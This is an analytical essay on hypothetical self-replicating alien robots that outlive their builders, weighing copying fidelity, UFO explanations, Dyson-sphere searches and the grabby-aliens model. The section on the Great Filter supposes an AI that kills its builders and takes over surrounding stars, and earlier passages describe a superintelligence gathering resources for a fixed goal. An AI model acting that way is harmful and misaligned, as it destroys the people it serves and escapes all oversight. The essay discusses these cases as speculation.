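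He describes two versions of these machines. In one, a superintelligent AI runs the machinery and can't change its final goal. In the other, the parent civilization may have disappeared long ago, and its robots keep spreading without the intelligence that created them. He calls these robots a form of technological life.

A superintelligence could repair almost anything and invent whatever it needed, but it would see the usual reasons to gather more matter and energy. The simpler robots would miss those reasons, but they might fail at the first problem their builders hadn't foreseen.

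Turchin is also unclear about the simpler robots' goals. He says they are locked into final goals, but then says they spread "without any clear goal". A robot with a fixed goal might build roller coasters at every star, which is very different from merely multiplying.

### Three novels about abandoned machines

Turchin compares his simpler robots with those in *The Invincible*, Stanisław Lem's novel first published in 1963. In the novel, robots from a crashed alien starship have evolved on a deserted planet for millions of years, and swarms of tiny machines have beaten the larger ones. Each machine in a swarm is almost mindless, but together they can defend themselves against a human warship. Lem called this evolution of non-living matter "necroevolution".

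The robots' descendants have lost their original purpose, whatever it was, but they haven't become colonizers either, contrary to Turchin's prediction about his zombies. On a single planet, a machine gains nothing by keeping the plans for a starship, and one that drops them can be smaller and easier to build. Evolution could therefore strand a line of machines on its planet. But if the line had already reached many stars, only the branches that kept their starships would reach more.

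NASA's study of self-replicating factories inspired James Hogan's *Code of the Lifemaker* (1983). In the novel, an alien species sends out robotic factories about a million years ago to prepare planets for settlement. Radiation from a supernova damages one of them, and it drifts off course to Saturn's moon Titan, where it starts building with corrupted instructions. The settlers never arrive, and the factory's descendants vary, compete and evolve into an ecology of machines, including intelligent robots who don't know where they came from.

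Fred Saberhagen's berserkers are doomsday weapons from a war between two alien species, and they still follow their orders to destroy all life long after the war has ended. Automated bases build more of them as needed. Their goal requires them to search every star, but not to build Dyson spheres. A machine that still serves a dead civilization's purposes may be far more dangerous than one that has lost them.

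Novelists choose how their machines turn out, so their stories aren't evidence about real ones. The stories do help show what a story about lasting, harmless robots has to assume. Lem's and Hogan's machines copy themselves too inaccurately to keep their original goals, while Saberhagen's keep a goal that drives them to every star.

### The argument in five premises

Turchin doesn't set out his idea as a formal argument. To end up with machines that last, keep an odd goal and leave most of the sky alone, it needs something like these premises:

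1. The builders vanish and their machines survive.
2. The machines copy themselves faithfully.
3. Their goal stays fixed while they run.
4. The goal needs little matter, or the machines are too limited to seek more.
5. No hungrier rival takes their place.

The first condition, that the probes outlive their builders, is harder to meet than it looks. Distance protects probes from a plague, a war or an asteroid on the builders' planet, but not from a fault in the builders' AI if the probes run the same AI. The builders also have to vanish without leaving a better successor. Turchin assumes that any civilization that doesn't destroy itself will develop AI with superhuman abilities. If that happened after the probes had left, the new AI might send faster probes after them.

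If the first probes advance at the pace of Freitas's REPRO, about 10 light-years every 1,083 years including construction, they will be 92 light-years from home after 10,000 years. A new fleet launched then, flying at half the speed of light without stopping, would catch them in less than 200 years. The first probes would keep the Galaxy to themselves only if their builders died out before launching anything better, or chose not to launch it. Simple leftover robots therefore fit best with a civilization that learned to build self-replicating probes and then collapsed before it built a superintelligence.

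The next two premises are separate, because a machine with an exact blueprint may still reinterpret its goal.

The last two premises are in tension. Machines that take little leave plenty for a rival, but the more they do to defend their stars, the more they have to take. A park with a few repair robots needs few resources, but adding enough weapons to hold off newcomers for a billion years might use up an entire planetary system.

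All five have to hold, so moderate doubts about each add up quickly. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding given that the previous ones held, the whole argument would have about a 33 per cent chance of holding. At 50 per cent each, it would have about a 3 per cent chance.

But long-lasting things can be common even if they rarely arise. Suppose that a civilization lasts three million years, that only one in 100 leaves robots of this kind, and that those robots last a billion years. On average, each civilization then accounts for three million years of living builders and ten million years of leftover robots, so at a random moment the Galaxy would contain about three times as many surviving lines of robots as living civilizations. This is probably the best reason to take the idea seriously, though it applies even more strongly to machines that last just as long and also expand.

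### How narrow the range is

The second and fourth premises concern how accurately the machines copy themselves and how much matter and energy their goal calls for. Combining the two gives six outcomes:

| Copying fidelity | Satiable goal | Unbounded goal |
|---|---|---|
| High | Leftover robots keep an odd goal and leave most matter alone | The goal survives, but planners enclose stars to serve it and simpler machines may strip planets |
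| Middling | The line survives but its goal drifts, and any variant that loses its limits spreads | The line spreads, faster variants take over the front, and the original goal may disappear |
| Low | The line breaks down near home and leaves ruins | The line breaks down near home, perhaps leaving more ruins |

Only the top-left cell describes machines that last and keep a modest, odd goal. Even there, the goal could change for reasons unrelated to copying, or a rival could arrive. The cells are not equally likely, so one cell out of six doesn't mean a one-in-six chance.

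Lines with moderate fidelity may also look like leftover robots for a long time. With the blueprint from the earlier examples, a factory that votes among five stored copies and rebuilds itself every 5,000 years has a 90 per cent chance of keeping every bit unchanged for 50 million years. An observer who arrived during that time couldn't tell it from one that would last forever.

The required copying accuracy depends on the number of machines. One such factory would pick up about two altered blueprints in a billion years. If a millionth of the blueprint describes the brake on reproduction, the chance that either alteration disables it is about two in a million.

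Now suppose the same machines keep a park at each of 100 billion stars. Over a billion years, they would copy themselves 20 million billion times. With five stored copies, about 200,000 of these copyings would produce a machine without a brake. Although seven stored copies are ample for filling the Galaxy once, they are barely adequate for maintaining the parks, because the expected number of machines without a brake would still be 0.7, which means a roughly even chance of at least one runaway.

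Stronger error-correcting codes would help only against independent errors. Faults that strike every stored copy at once would still have more chances to occur in a larger population. A machine that cared about keeping its goal might therefore limit how far it spread. Vinding similarly suggests in *Essays on UFOs and Related Conjectures* that aggressive expansion might weaken an advanced civilization's internal coordination and let its goals drift.

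Such caution would make leftover robots very hard to find. A visitor would have almost no chance of coming across a line that occupies one star in 100 billion. To be common, the machines would need a goal that takes them to nearly every star but uses little at each, such as building one small park per planetary system. This goal requires very accurate copying and exposes the machines to rivals everywhere, so they would be less likely to keep it than machines that stay at a few stars.

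### Can a machine cross space and still be too limited to want more?

The simpler version of Turchin's robots depends on the second half of the fourth premise. A machine clever enough to reach another star and build a factory there may also be clever enough to see the use of a Dyson sphere.

Turchin points out that a mouse's body is far more complex than its behaviour. A machine could likewise carry technology it could never have invented. He thinks that if the reported objects in the sky are alien machines, their designers must have been much more intelligent than whatever now operates them.

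The comparison with mice makes it quite believable that a probe could be competent without understanding what it does, but mice breed as freely as bacteria, so the comparison doesn't suggest that probes would use few resources. A mouse also inherits behaviour that worked for its ancestors in similar fields and barns, whereas a probe's builders may never have seen anything like the place where it lands.

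Crossing space is the easier part of a probe's task. The motions of stars can be predicted centuries ahead, so a fixed program could do much of the navigation, and human spacecraft with no goals of their own have already travelled beyond the planets. Building a factory from unfamiliar rock is harder and might require the probe to plan.

A narrow planner may seek extra resources even for a narrow job. Suppose that a factory needs 1,000 tonnes of molybdenum by a certain date, and that any one mine could supply it but has a 10 per cent chance of failing. One mine gives a 90 per cent chance of success, two give 99 per cent and three give 99.9 per cent. A program that always tries to improve its chances will keep digging mines, while one that accepts 99 per cent will stop at two.

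Both programs are equally good at mining, but the second takes less matter because its instructions define when a result is good enough. Machines could therefore be clever enough to spread and still leave most matter alone, if every job they did had a limit. Engineers would have ordinary reasons to set such limits, since a factory that kept improving its supply of molybdenum would never build the starship.

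The argument seems much more plausible for simple robots that somebody built for a small job and then abandoned than for Turchin's zombies, the wreckage of a crashed AI. A crash would have to be very selective, removing the AI's ability or wish to gather more resources but leaving intact its ability to smelt ore, make computers and land on distant moons. Random damage would more often stop the machine altogether, or destroy the limits and leave the machinery running.

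Turchin's own assessment leans the other way. In a table that compares levels of intelligence with possible goals, he marks a random goal as plausible for a superintelligence, and as plausible with a question mark for animals or robots. He also argues in his 2018 paper that the fastest self-replicating machines are the most likely to be near Earth, and that these probably have advanced AI. If he is right, humans would be least likely to encounter the simplest leftover robots.

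### Leftover robots as an explanation of sightings

Turchin applies the idea to reports of strange objects in the sky. For the sake of argument, he assumes that one famous encounter was real. In 2004, members of the US aircraft carrier *Nimitz*'s group reported a fast-moving object shaped like a Tic Tac mint. *The New York Times* published an article about it in 2017. The US Department of Defense confirmed in 2020 that a video of the encounter was authentic, but this doesn't establish what the video shows.

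Leftover robots appeal to Turchin because they could be very capable and still seem stupid. According to the reports, the objects fly better than any aircraft but do nothing that looks especially clever. If they belonged to intelligent visitors who wanted to study Earth in secret, nobody should see them. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's offer to bet at 100 to 1 against anything involving visible, intelligent aliens. An abandoned machine might not try to hide and might have no sensible reason for being there.

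This also answers some older objections to the idea that UFOs are alien spacecraft. Turchin recounts five arguments that the UFO writer Jacques Vallee published in 1990. Three of them are that there are far too many reported close encounters for a survey of the planet, that the supposed visitors behave nothing like scientists, and that similar reports go back through recorded history. None of this would be surprising if ancient robots were carrying out a pointless routine. The other two are harder to answer. Vallee argued that beings from another planet are unlikely to look human, and that some witnesses describe objects that seem to manipulate space and time. Being abandoned by their builders wouldn't make robots look human or give them that ability.

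Turchin himself has reservations. He considers clouds of tiny robots as one way the machines might work, but says they wouldn't explain where the objects get their energy or how they accelerate and vanish so suddenly. Hardly anyone reports finding strange particles afterwards either. He also offers an ordinary explanation of the *Nimitz* case, in which a jet filmed something mundane and people later embellished the story. He prefers the hypothesis that electromagnetic beings with a non-human kind of intelligence are responsible. But he admits that no hard science supports the possibility of machines made from knots in electromagnetic fields, so this explanation seems no better supported than leftover robots.

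In 2018, Turchin was more sceptical about alien starships. He noted that people once took lights in the sky for angels and later for an unknown inventor's airships, so each explanation reflects its period more than the thing observed. Abandoned self-replicating robots are the sort of explanation one would expect at a time when people worry about AI.

His most serious reservation is that an incomprehensible superintelligence is "too universal" as an explanation, because it could account for anything, as God's will could. He makes this complaint about the superintelligent version, but it applies to simpler robots with random goals as well. Let R be the hypothesis that such robots cause the sightings, M the hypothesis that mistakes and hoaxes do, and E the reports themselves. Bayes's rule gives

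odds of R against M after the reports = odds before × P(E | R) / P(E | M).

Suppose that robots with random goals could behave in a million equally likely ways, only one of which would produce the reports people actually make. P(E | R) is then one in a million. If mistakes and hoaxes had a 1 per cent chance of producing the same pattern, they would be 10,000 times more likely than the robots to produce it. Robots whose goal is to fly around looking like UFOs would fit the reports perfectly, but that is only one of the million possible goals, so this hypothesis starts out a million times less likely than robots in general. The actual numbers are unknown, but choosing the goal to match the reports does not make the robot explanation more likely.

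If the robots copy themselves faithfully, the idea predicts that a line that has kept the same goal for millions of years shouldn't change its habits within a century. But reports of things in the sky have changed a great deal. Turchin lists airships in the nineteenth century, "ghost rockets" in the 1940s, and then flying saucers and drones. We would expect such changes if witnesses interpreted what they saw through the technology they knew.

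Turchin suggests that tiny robots might imitate whatever is flying at the time, because natural selection would favour those with the best camouflage. But selection requires inherited differences, and robots that evolve so readily would probably lose their original goal. He also points out that the robots apparently imitate aircraft badly enough for people to notice, so they would hardly fool an advanced enemy. They would do better to hide in small numbers inside an asteroid.

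Another difficulty is the poor quality of the evidence. Turchin calculates from Vallee's estimate that one person in 20 has seen a UAP that people are watching about 100 of them at any moment. If so many machines were making no effort to hide, clear and independent recordings should be plentiful by now. He quotes an online commenter who says that 1950s radar seems to have detected the objects more easily than modern radar does, which suggests faulty observations rather than self-replicating probes. Turchin considers a "UAP police" that removes the evidence, but this brings back the competent, secretive intelligence that leftover robots were supposed to make unnecessary.

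Vinding argues for taking probes near Earth seriously without assuming that they behave absurdly. His probes would study young civilizations to learn what other advanced civilizations may be like, and would eventually stop the young ones from becoming rivals. He thinks there may be a 1 to 10 per cent chance that Earth's descendants will send out such probes. If one civilization's probes observe 1,000 others at roughly humanity's stage, a civilization picked at random from the 1,001 has a 1,000 in 1,001 chance of being one of the observed. He concludes that anyone who thinks humans might send such probes should find it even more likely that another civilization's probes are already observing humans.

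The conclusion depends on how many civilizations the probes find. If one civilization's probes find k others on average, the observed civilizations make up k/(k + 1) of the total. Turchin's 2018 paper assumes fewer than one civilization per galaxy. If probes that stayed in their home galaxy found an average of 0.1 others, only one civilization in 11 would be under observation. The same reasoning would apply to leftover robots, but their goal would also have to bring them to inhabited planets.

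Vinding's observers and Turchin's robots would respond differently to human progress. The observers should take more interest as human technology approaches the limits of what is possible, and should intervene before it gets there. Robots running an abandoned amusement park would have no reason to react unless humans interfered with the rides.

The robots could still be dangerous. Turchin warns that people can infer little from a long peaceful record when machines have absurd goals, and imagines robots that destroy a habitable planet every 500,000 years as an ancient ritual. If they did this at regular intervals, there would be only a 1 per cent chance of it happening during 5,000 years of written history.

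## What the sky and the Solar System show

The Moon's surface and the light of other galaxies record much longer periods than written history does. The traces we should expect to find in them depend on how much any replicators consume and whether those replicators still work. Here, "hungry" replicators are those that take all the matter and energy they can reach.

| Outcome | What it would leave |
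|---|---|
| Hungry replicators, still working | Stars, perhaps whole galaxies, that are faint in visible light and bright in the infrared |
| Hungry replicators that have failed | Missing planets, and swarms of collectors that grind themselves to dust |
| A line that broke down near home | Derelict factories within a few hundred light-years of the builders |
| Quiet leftover robots | A small factory at some or all stars, a few mining scars and hardly any extra heat |
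| Dormant machines | Inert objects |
| No replicators | Nothing |

### Looking for waste heat

A Dyson sphere at around room temperature would glow most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres. NASA's Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE) mapped the whole sky at four infrared wavelengths from 3.4 to 22 micrometres, so astronomers can look for this glow in existing data.

In 2015, Griffith and colleagues searched about 100,000 galaxies for signs that starlight was being turned into mid-infrared heat, and reported the results in the third part of *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*. They found no galaxy that converted more than 85 per cent of its starlight this way. Only 50 were bright enough in the infrared to have converted more than half, and dust around newly formed stars can also make a galaxy that bright.

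If one galaxy in 33,000 had almost all its stars enclosed, a survey of 100,000 galaxies would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such galaxy. This assumes that galaxies are enclosed independently. Machines that travelled between galaxies would fill whole groups of neighbouring galaxies, so the survey might amount to only a few separate tests. The survey also couldn't pick out a galaxy with a tenth of its stars enclosed, even though such a galaxy could contain ten billion Dyson spheres.

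Searches of individual stars set tighter limits on Dyson spheres in the Milky Way. *Project Hephaistos I* (2022) combined WISE data with visible-light measurements from the Gaia satellite. It found that fewer than about one in 50,000 stars within 326 light-years could have a room-temperature sphere that absorbs 90 per cent of the star's light. The limits are much weaker for partial spheres, because dust around young stars can also produce a moderate infrared excess.

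In the second *Project Hephaistos* paper, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) then searched about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years for partial Dyson spheres. They kept stars that were brighter than expected at 12 and 22 micrometres and showed no obvious sign of youth. Seven remained, labelled A to G, all M dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. If Dyson spheres caused the excess brightness, they would emit 7 to 17 per cent of the total energy as heat.

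A tenth of the output of a star 3 per cent as luminous as the Sun is about 10²⁴ watts. That is roughly a thousand trillion times the output of a gigawatt amusement park, so this kind of search could not detect one.

### What became of the candidates

The seven candidates are uncertain because WISE's images are blurry. The images spread a point of light over about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres and 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a distant galaxy almost directly behind a star can add its infrared light to the star's. Some galaxies have a central black hole that heats thick surrounding dust, which makes them bright at these wavelengths and nearly invisible at shorter ones.

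Three of the candidates, A, B and G, had radio sources near them in the sky, although M dwarfs rarely emit steady radio waves that telescopes can detect. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025), in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos*, examined the source near G with networks of radio telescopes. They found that it is the active core of a background galaxy, about 5 arcseconds from the star.

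In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked the other six candidates and three later additions, H, I and J. They compared each star's position with the centre of the infrared glow, since the two should coincide if the heat comes from the star. They also searched older images for faint neighbours. Candidates D and I showed no obvious contamination.

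The James Webb Space Telescope, which produces much sharper images than WISE, observed candidates D and E in 2025. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, report a background galaxy about 1 arcsecond from each star. A Dyson sphere warm enough to match the WISE data would be less than 0.01 arcseconds across, far too small for the telescope to separate from its star. For candidate D, the star supplies about 80 per cent of the light at 5.6 micrometres but only about 2 per cent at 15. Neither star shows any sign of an infrared excess of its own.

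| Candidate | Evidence as of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| D, E | Webb images and spectra show that background galaxies cause the excess |
| G | Radio images show an active galaxy about 5 arcseconds away |
| B, C | Significant contamination in archival data |
| A | A nearby radio source suggests contamination |
| F, H, J | Marginal signs of contamination |
| I | No obvious sign in archival data |

Candidate I is the best one left, but the case for it is weak because Candidate D also passed the archival checks, and Webb still found a galaxy beside it.

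The original team had expected only two or three such coincidences. They estimated that a suitable galaxy would lie within 3.25 arcseconds of about one star in 83,000, and applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at its two longest wavelengths. Zackrisson and colleagues now think it was a mistake to count only those stars, because a background galaxy may be the only reason WISE detected a star at those wavelengths. Applied to all five million stars, the same rate gives about 60 coincidences. They consider 60 too high, since other checks would have ruled out many of these pairs. Still, chance alignments with faint, dusty galaxies could account for all seven original candidates.

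### How long an abandoned swarm would last

A Dyson sphere might seem like the perfect ruin, so big that it would outlast its builders by billions of years. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, shows that it would probably be among the first things to go. The collectors orbit in every direction, and without working guidance they collide. For a thick swarm with random orbits, the average time before a collector is hit is roughly

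t = P / (2πF),

where P is the orbital period and F is the share of the star's surroundings that the collectors cover. A complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun has a P of one year and an F of 1, so t is about two months. The destruction would actually go faster, because every collision throws out fragments that can smash more collectors. In Lacki's model, these fragments could grind down the whole swarm in a few days.

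Even if builders put the collectors in orbits that never cross, the orbits wouldn't stay that way. The pull of a planet like Jupiter can stretch steeply tilted circular orbits into long ellipses over about 150,000 years. Lacki estimates that planets like Jupiter and Saturn would destabilize a swarm within a few million years at most, and a close companion star could do it within thousands of years. Even a sparse swarm of 340 Earth-sized screens, meant only to be noticed when they passed in front of the star, would last about a million years once its orbits became random.

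In *Dust to Dust* (2026), Lacki expects the longest-lived abandoned swarms to be cold and far from their stars, especially stars without companions. These would be hard to find with WISE, because colder objects radiate at longer wavelengths.

A warm, complete Dyson sphere that astronomers could see today would therefore almost certainly have something maintaining it, which could equally be a living civilization or a line of energy-hungry robots that had outlived one. The lack of such spheres is evidence against both. It is only very weak evidence against machines that enclosed a star and broke down ten million years ago, because their swarm would be dust by now.

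Lacki also questions whether robots would outlast their builders. A civilization is itself a self-repairing system, he points out, so if it can't last, it's unclear why its self-repairing machines would. They might last because they are simpler, scattered over many stars, and free of whatever conflict destroyed their builders. But anyone who argues this would have to show that these advantages outweigh the loss of everyone who could fix an unforeseen fault. Lacki's example of long-term survival is Earth's biosphere, which has lasted billions of years by replicating. Its species kept changing and dying out during that time, so it is a better precedent for machines that survive than for machines that keep an odd goal.

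### Traces in the Solar System

If quiet robots have a factory at every star, one is in the Solar System, where a telescope or spacecraft could in principle find it. Ellery asks what self-replicating probes would leave behind there. He expects them to visit most stars, because even a tenth of the Sun's proportion of heavy elements is enough to form planets and supply raw material.

Asteroids are the obvious place to look for mining, but Ellery thinks the evidence would be hard to recognize. A factory that has to make all its own parts can't waste much, so it would recycle its chemicals and reuse broken machines. The clays it might produce by treating rock with acid resemble minerals that occur naturally on asteroids. Many asteroids are also loose piles of rubble, where a quarry might look like natural damage. A chance find of a porcelain insulator would be conclusive evidence.

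Ellery thinks the Moon is a better site for a factory, because its gravity makes materials easier to handle and it has useful ores. A lunar factory would need power through the long nights, and he suggests nuclear reactors that turn thorium into uranium-233 and split it, leaving neodymium-144 and barium-137 among the waste. An abnormal ratio of thorium to either of these could reveal an old reactor. Scientists used a similar clue at Oklo in Gabon, where a shortage of uranium-235 revealed that a uranium deposit had worked as a natural reactor 1.8 billion years ago.

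The amount of waste the machines leave would depend on how ambitious their goals are. Ellery imagines 1.5 million lunar factories drawing 3 terawatts and burning almost 4,000 tonnes of thorium a year. Even after 1,000 years, they would have used less than a millionth of the thorium in the Moon's crust, so the best chance of detecting them would be to find places where the waste had collected. A single factory drawing 2 megawatts would burn about 2.5 kilograms a year. After a million years, its waste would weigh roughly 2,500 tonnes and might all lie in one buried heap.

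Taking fuel from Jupiter would be even less conspicuous. A probe based on the Daedalus design, with enough fuel to stop at its destination, would need about 760,000 tonnes of helium-3. Astronomers would have to measure the helium-3 in Jupiter's upper atmosphere to about one part in a trillion to notice the loss.

Ellery also proposes that a probe might bury a gift on the Moon in exchange for the resources it had taken. The probe would leave the gift, perhaps a universal constructor, where only a technically advanced species could reach it. This would suit a probe built to trade, but robots that run an amusement park would have no reason to leave a gift.

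NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has taken photographs of the Moon showing objects half a metre across. Ellery considers the Earth and Moon mapped well enough to rule out artefacts on the surface, though not buried ones. That seems too confident for the Moon, since the photographs may not all have been examined. The automated searches he describes were tests around known landing and crash sites, where programs found objects such as the Apollo 15 lander. Another method, which looks for shapes unlike natural terrain, flagged parts of Mars as possibly artificial, so these programs also raise false alarms.

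The search beyond the Moon has barely started. Ellery cites an estimate that missions have covered only a limited part of the Solar System well enough to find a ten-metre object. Spacecraft have taken close-up pictures of about 20 of the more than one million known asteroids. Freitas placed his proposed factory on a moon of a Jupiter-like planet, but most of Jupiter's small outer moons have only been seen as points of light.

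Dead machines might be easier to find than working ones if they had shiny surfaces. Lacki calculates that the Rubin Observatory's sky survey could detect sunlight glinting off a flat mirror of only 100 square centimetres as far from the Earth as the Sun is, if the mirror wasn't spinning. The glint would last for hours, whereas glints from satellites around the Earth last for seconds. But the chance of catching any one mirror in a single picture of the whole sky is about five in a million. With 1,000 independent pictures, the chance would be 0.5 per cent for one mirror, and 99 per cent for at least one of 1,000 mirrors.

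Debris from ruined swarms might also have drifted into the Solar System. Once collisions break the collectors into grains about a thousandth of a millimetre across, starlight can push the grains into interstellar space. Lacki suggests that some grains could land softly enough on the Moon to remain recognizable for billions of years, though nobody has found one yet.

### Why expanding machines can't explain an empty sky

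The Great Filter is Robin Hanson's name for whatever keeps lifeless matter from becoming a civilization that visibly spreads through space. Since nobody sees such civilizations, at least one step on the way must be very hard. People who worry about AI sometimes suggest that the hard step is surviving AI, and that civilizations keep building machines that destroy them.

Katja Grace argued in a 2010 blog post that AI disasters can't be the Great Filter if the machines expand. A disaster can be part of the filter only if it also stops whatever comes next from colonizing space. An AI that killed its builders and then took over the surrounding stars would be as visible as the builders would have been, and probably better at spreading. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a 2012 LessWrong post, makes the same argument about "unfriendly" AI. If such machines usually ended civilizations, humans should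 be able to see them, or one should already have wiped humans out.

The argument depends on the machines consuming matter and energy on a large scale. A civilization could instead die and leave behind robots that don't visibly change the sky. Such a civilization would have been filtered out, so an AI disaster could still explain part of the silence.

Leftover robots with odd goals only partly explain an empty sky, because a single lineage that built Dyson spheres would be visible however many others did not. The explanation works only if nearly all the machines build nothing we could see, if very few civilizations ever make such machines, or if the machines that don't build Dyson spheres suppress those that would.

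### Expanders too fast to see

Machines that consume resources on a large scale could also exist elsewhere in the universe, where their light hasn't reached us yet. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea in what is usually called the grabby-aliens model. In the model, grabby, or loud, civilizations expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and prevent new civilizations from arising there.

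The model starts from the question of why humans appeared so early. If advanced life needs n very unlikely steps, the chance that a planet has completed them all grows roughly as its age to the power n. With six steps, doubling the time available raises the chance 64-fold. Some small stars will shine for trillions of years, so nearly all advanced life should appear long after today. Hanson and his co-authors suggest that humans are early because grabby civilizations will eventually fill the universe, and any civilization that arises independently must do so before then.

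An expanding civilization could be hard to see from outside because it may already occupy much of the space its light has reached. If it expands at a fraction β of the speed of light, then after a time t its light fills a sphere of radius ct and its territory fills one of radius βct. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the civilization therefore occupies a fraction β³ of the volume its light has reached.

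| Expansion speed (share of light speed) | Share of places in view already occupied | Warning for an observer 100 million light-years away |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 900 million years |
| 50% | 12.5% | 100 million years |
| 90% | 73% | 11 million years |
| 99% | 97% | 1 million years |

If the expanders travel at 99 per cent of light speed, almost everyone who might have seen them has already been displaced or never came into existence, and the observers who remain mostly see an empty sky.

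Hanson and his co-authors set the number of steps from the history of life on Earth and assume that humanity's date is typical of when grabby civilizations arise. They infer a high speed because nobody sees any such civilizations, so the speed can't serve as independent evidence. On these assumptions, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and humans could meet one in 200 million to two billion years. The steps are a weak point. Ellery notes that other researchers have criticized the idea that life had to pass through several very unlikely ones.

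Probes like REPRO would give observers in the same galaxy much more warning than fast ones, because they advance at less than 1 per cent of light speed once building time is included. An observer 10,000 light-years from their starting point would have about a million years to notice stars enclosed in Dyson spheres before the probes arrived.

The model also suggests that quiet robots are rare. If quiet civilizations sometimes turn into loud ones, Hanson and his co-authors calculate that the chance of this must be as low as about one in 10,000 before we should expect even one other quiet civilization ever to have been active in the Milky Way. Robots that copy themselves faithfully for a billion years don't change this, because a civilization still has to arise in the Galaxy to build the first one.

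### Weighing the possibilities

Bayes's rule can show how much these observations change the probabilities of three hypotheses about the Milky Way: hungry replicators have spread through most of it and still work, quiet leftover robots have a factory at nearly every star, or there are no replicators. The likelihoods below are illustrative, and each hypothesis starts with the same probability.

| Hypothesis | Chance of finding no enclosed stars nearby | Chance of finding no artefact so far | Probability before | Probability after |
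|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry replicators | 0.001 | 1 | 33.3% | 0.05% |
| Quiet leftover robots | 0.99 | 0.99 | 33.3% | 49.5% |
| No replicators | 1 | 1 | 33.3% | 50.5% |

The 0.001 allows for a small chance that hungry machines missed this region or use swarms too cold for WISE to detect. Machines that missed the region would probably have left nothing in the Solar System either, so the value beside the 0.001 is 1. Quiet robots get 0.99 for the stars because one of their lines might have turned hungry, and 0.99 for artefacts because searches so far had little chance of finding a small factory.

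The probability of quiet robots rises from 33 to 49.5 per cent, but only because hungry replicators are ruled out. The odds of quiet robots against no replicators barely change, from 1:1 to about 0.98:1. Equal starting probabilities also strongly favour a hypothesis that needs so many things to go right. If quiet robots started at 1 per cent, hungry ones at 49 and no replicators at 50, quiet robots would end up at only about 1.9 per cent.

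The result for hungry replicators doesn't rule out machines that set out too recently for their light to have reached us. It also doesn't rule out machines that died out long ago and whose swarms have turned to dust, although these would also have to have left the Solar System's planets intact.

A thorough search of the Solar System would distinguish between the last two hypotheses much better than another survey of the stars. Suppose the search had a 90 per cent chance of finding a factory if there was one, and found nothing. If we again start from equal probabilities, the probability of the quiet-robot hypothesis would fall to about 9 per cent. But if the robots occupied only one star in a million, we would learn almost nothing about them from the same search.
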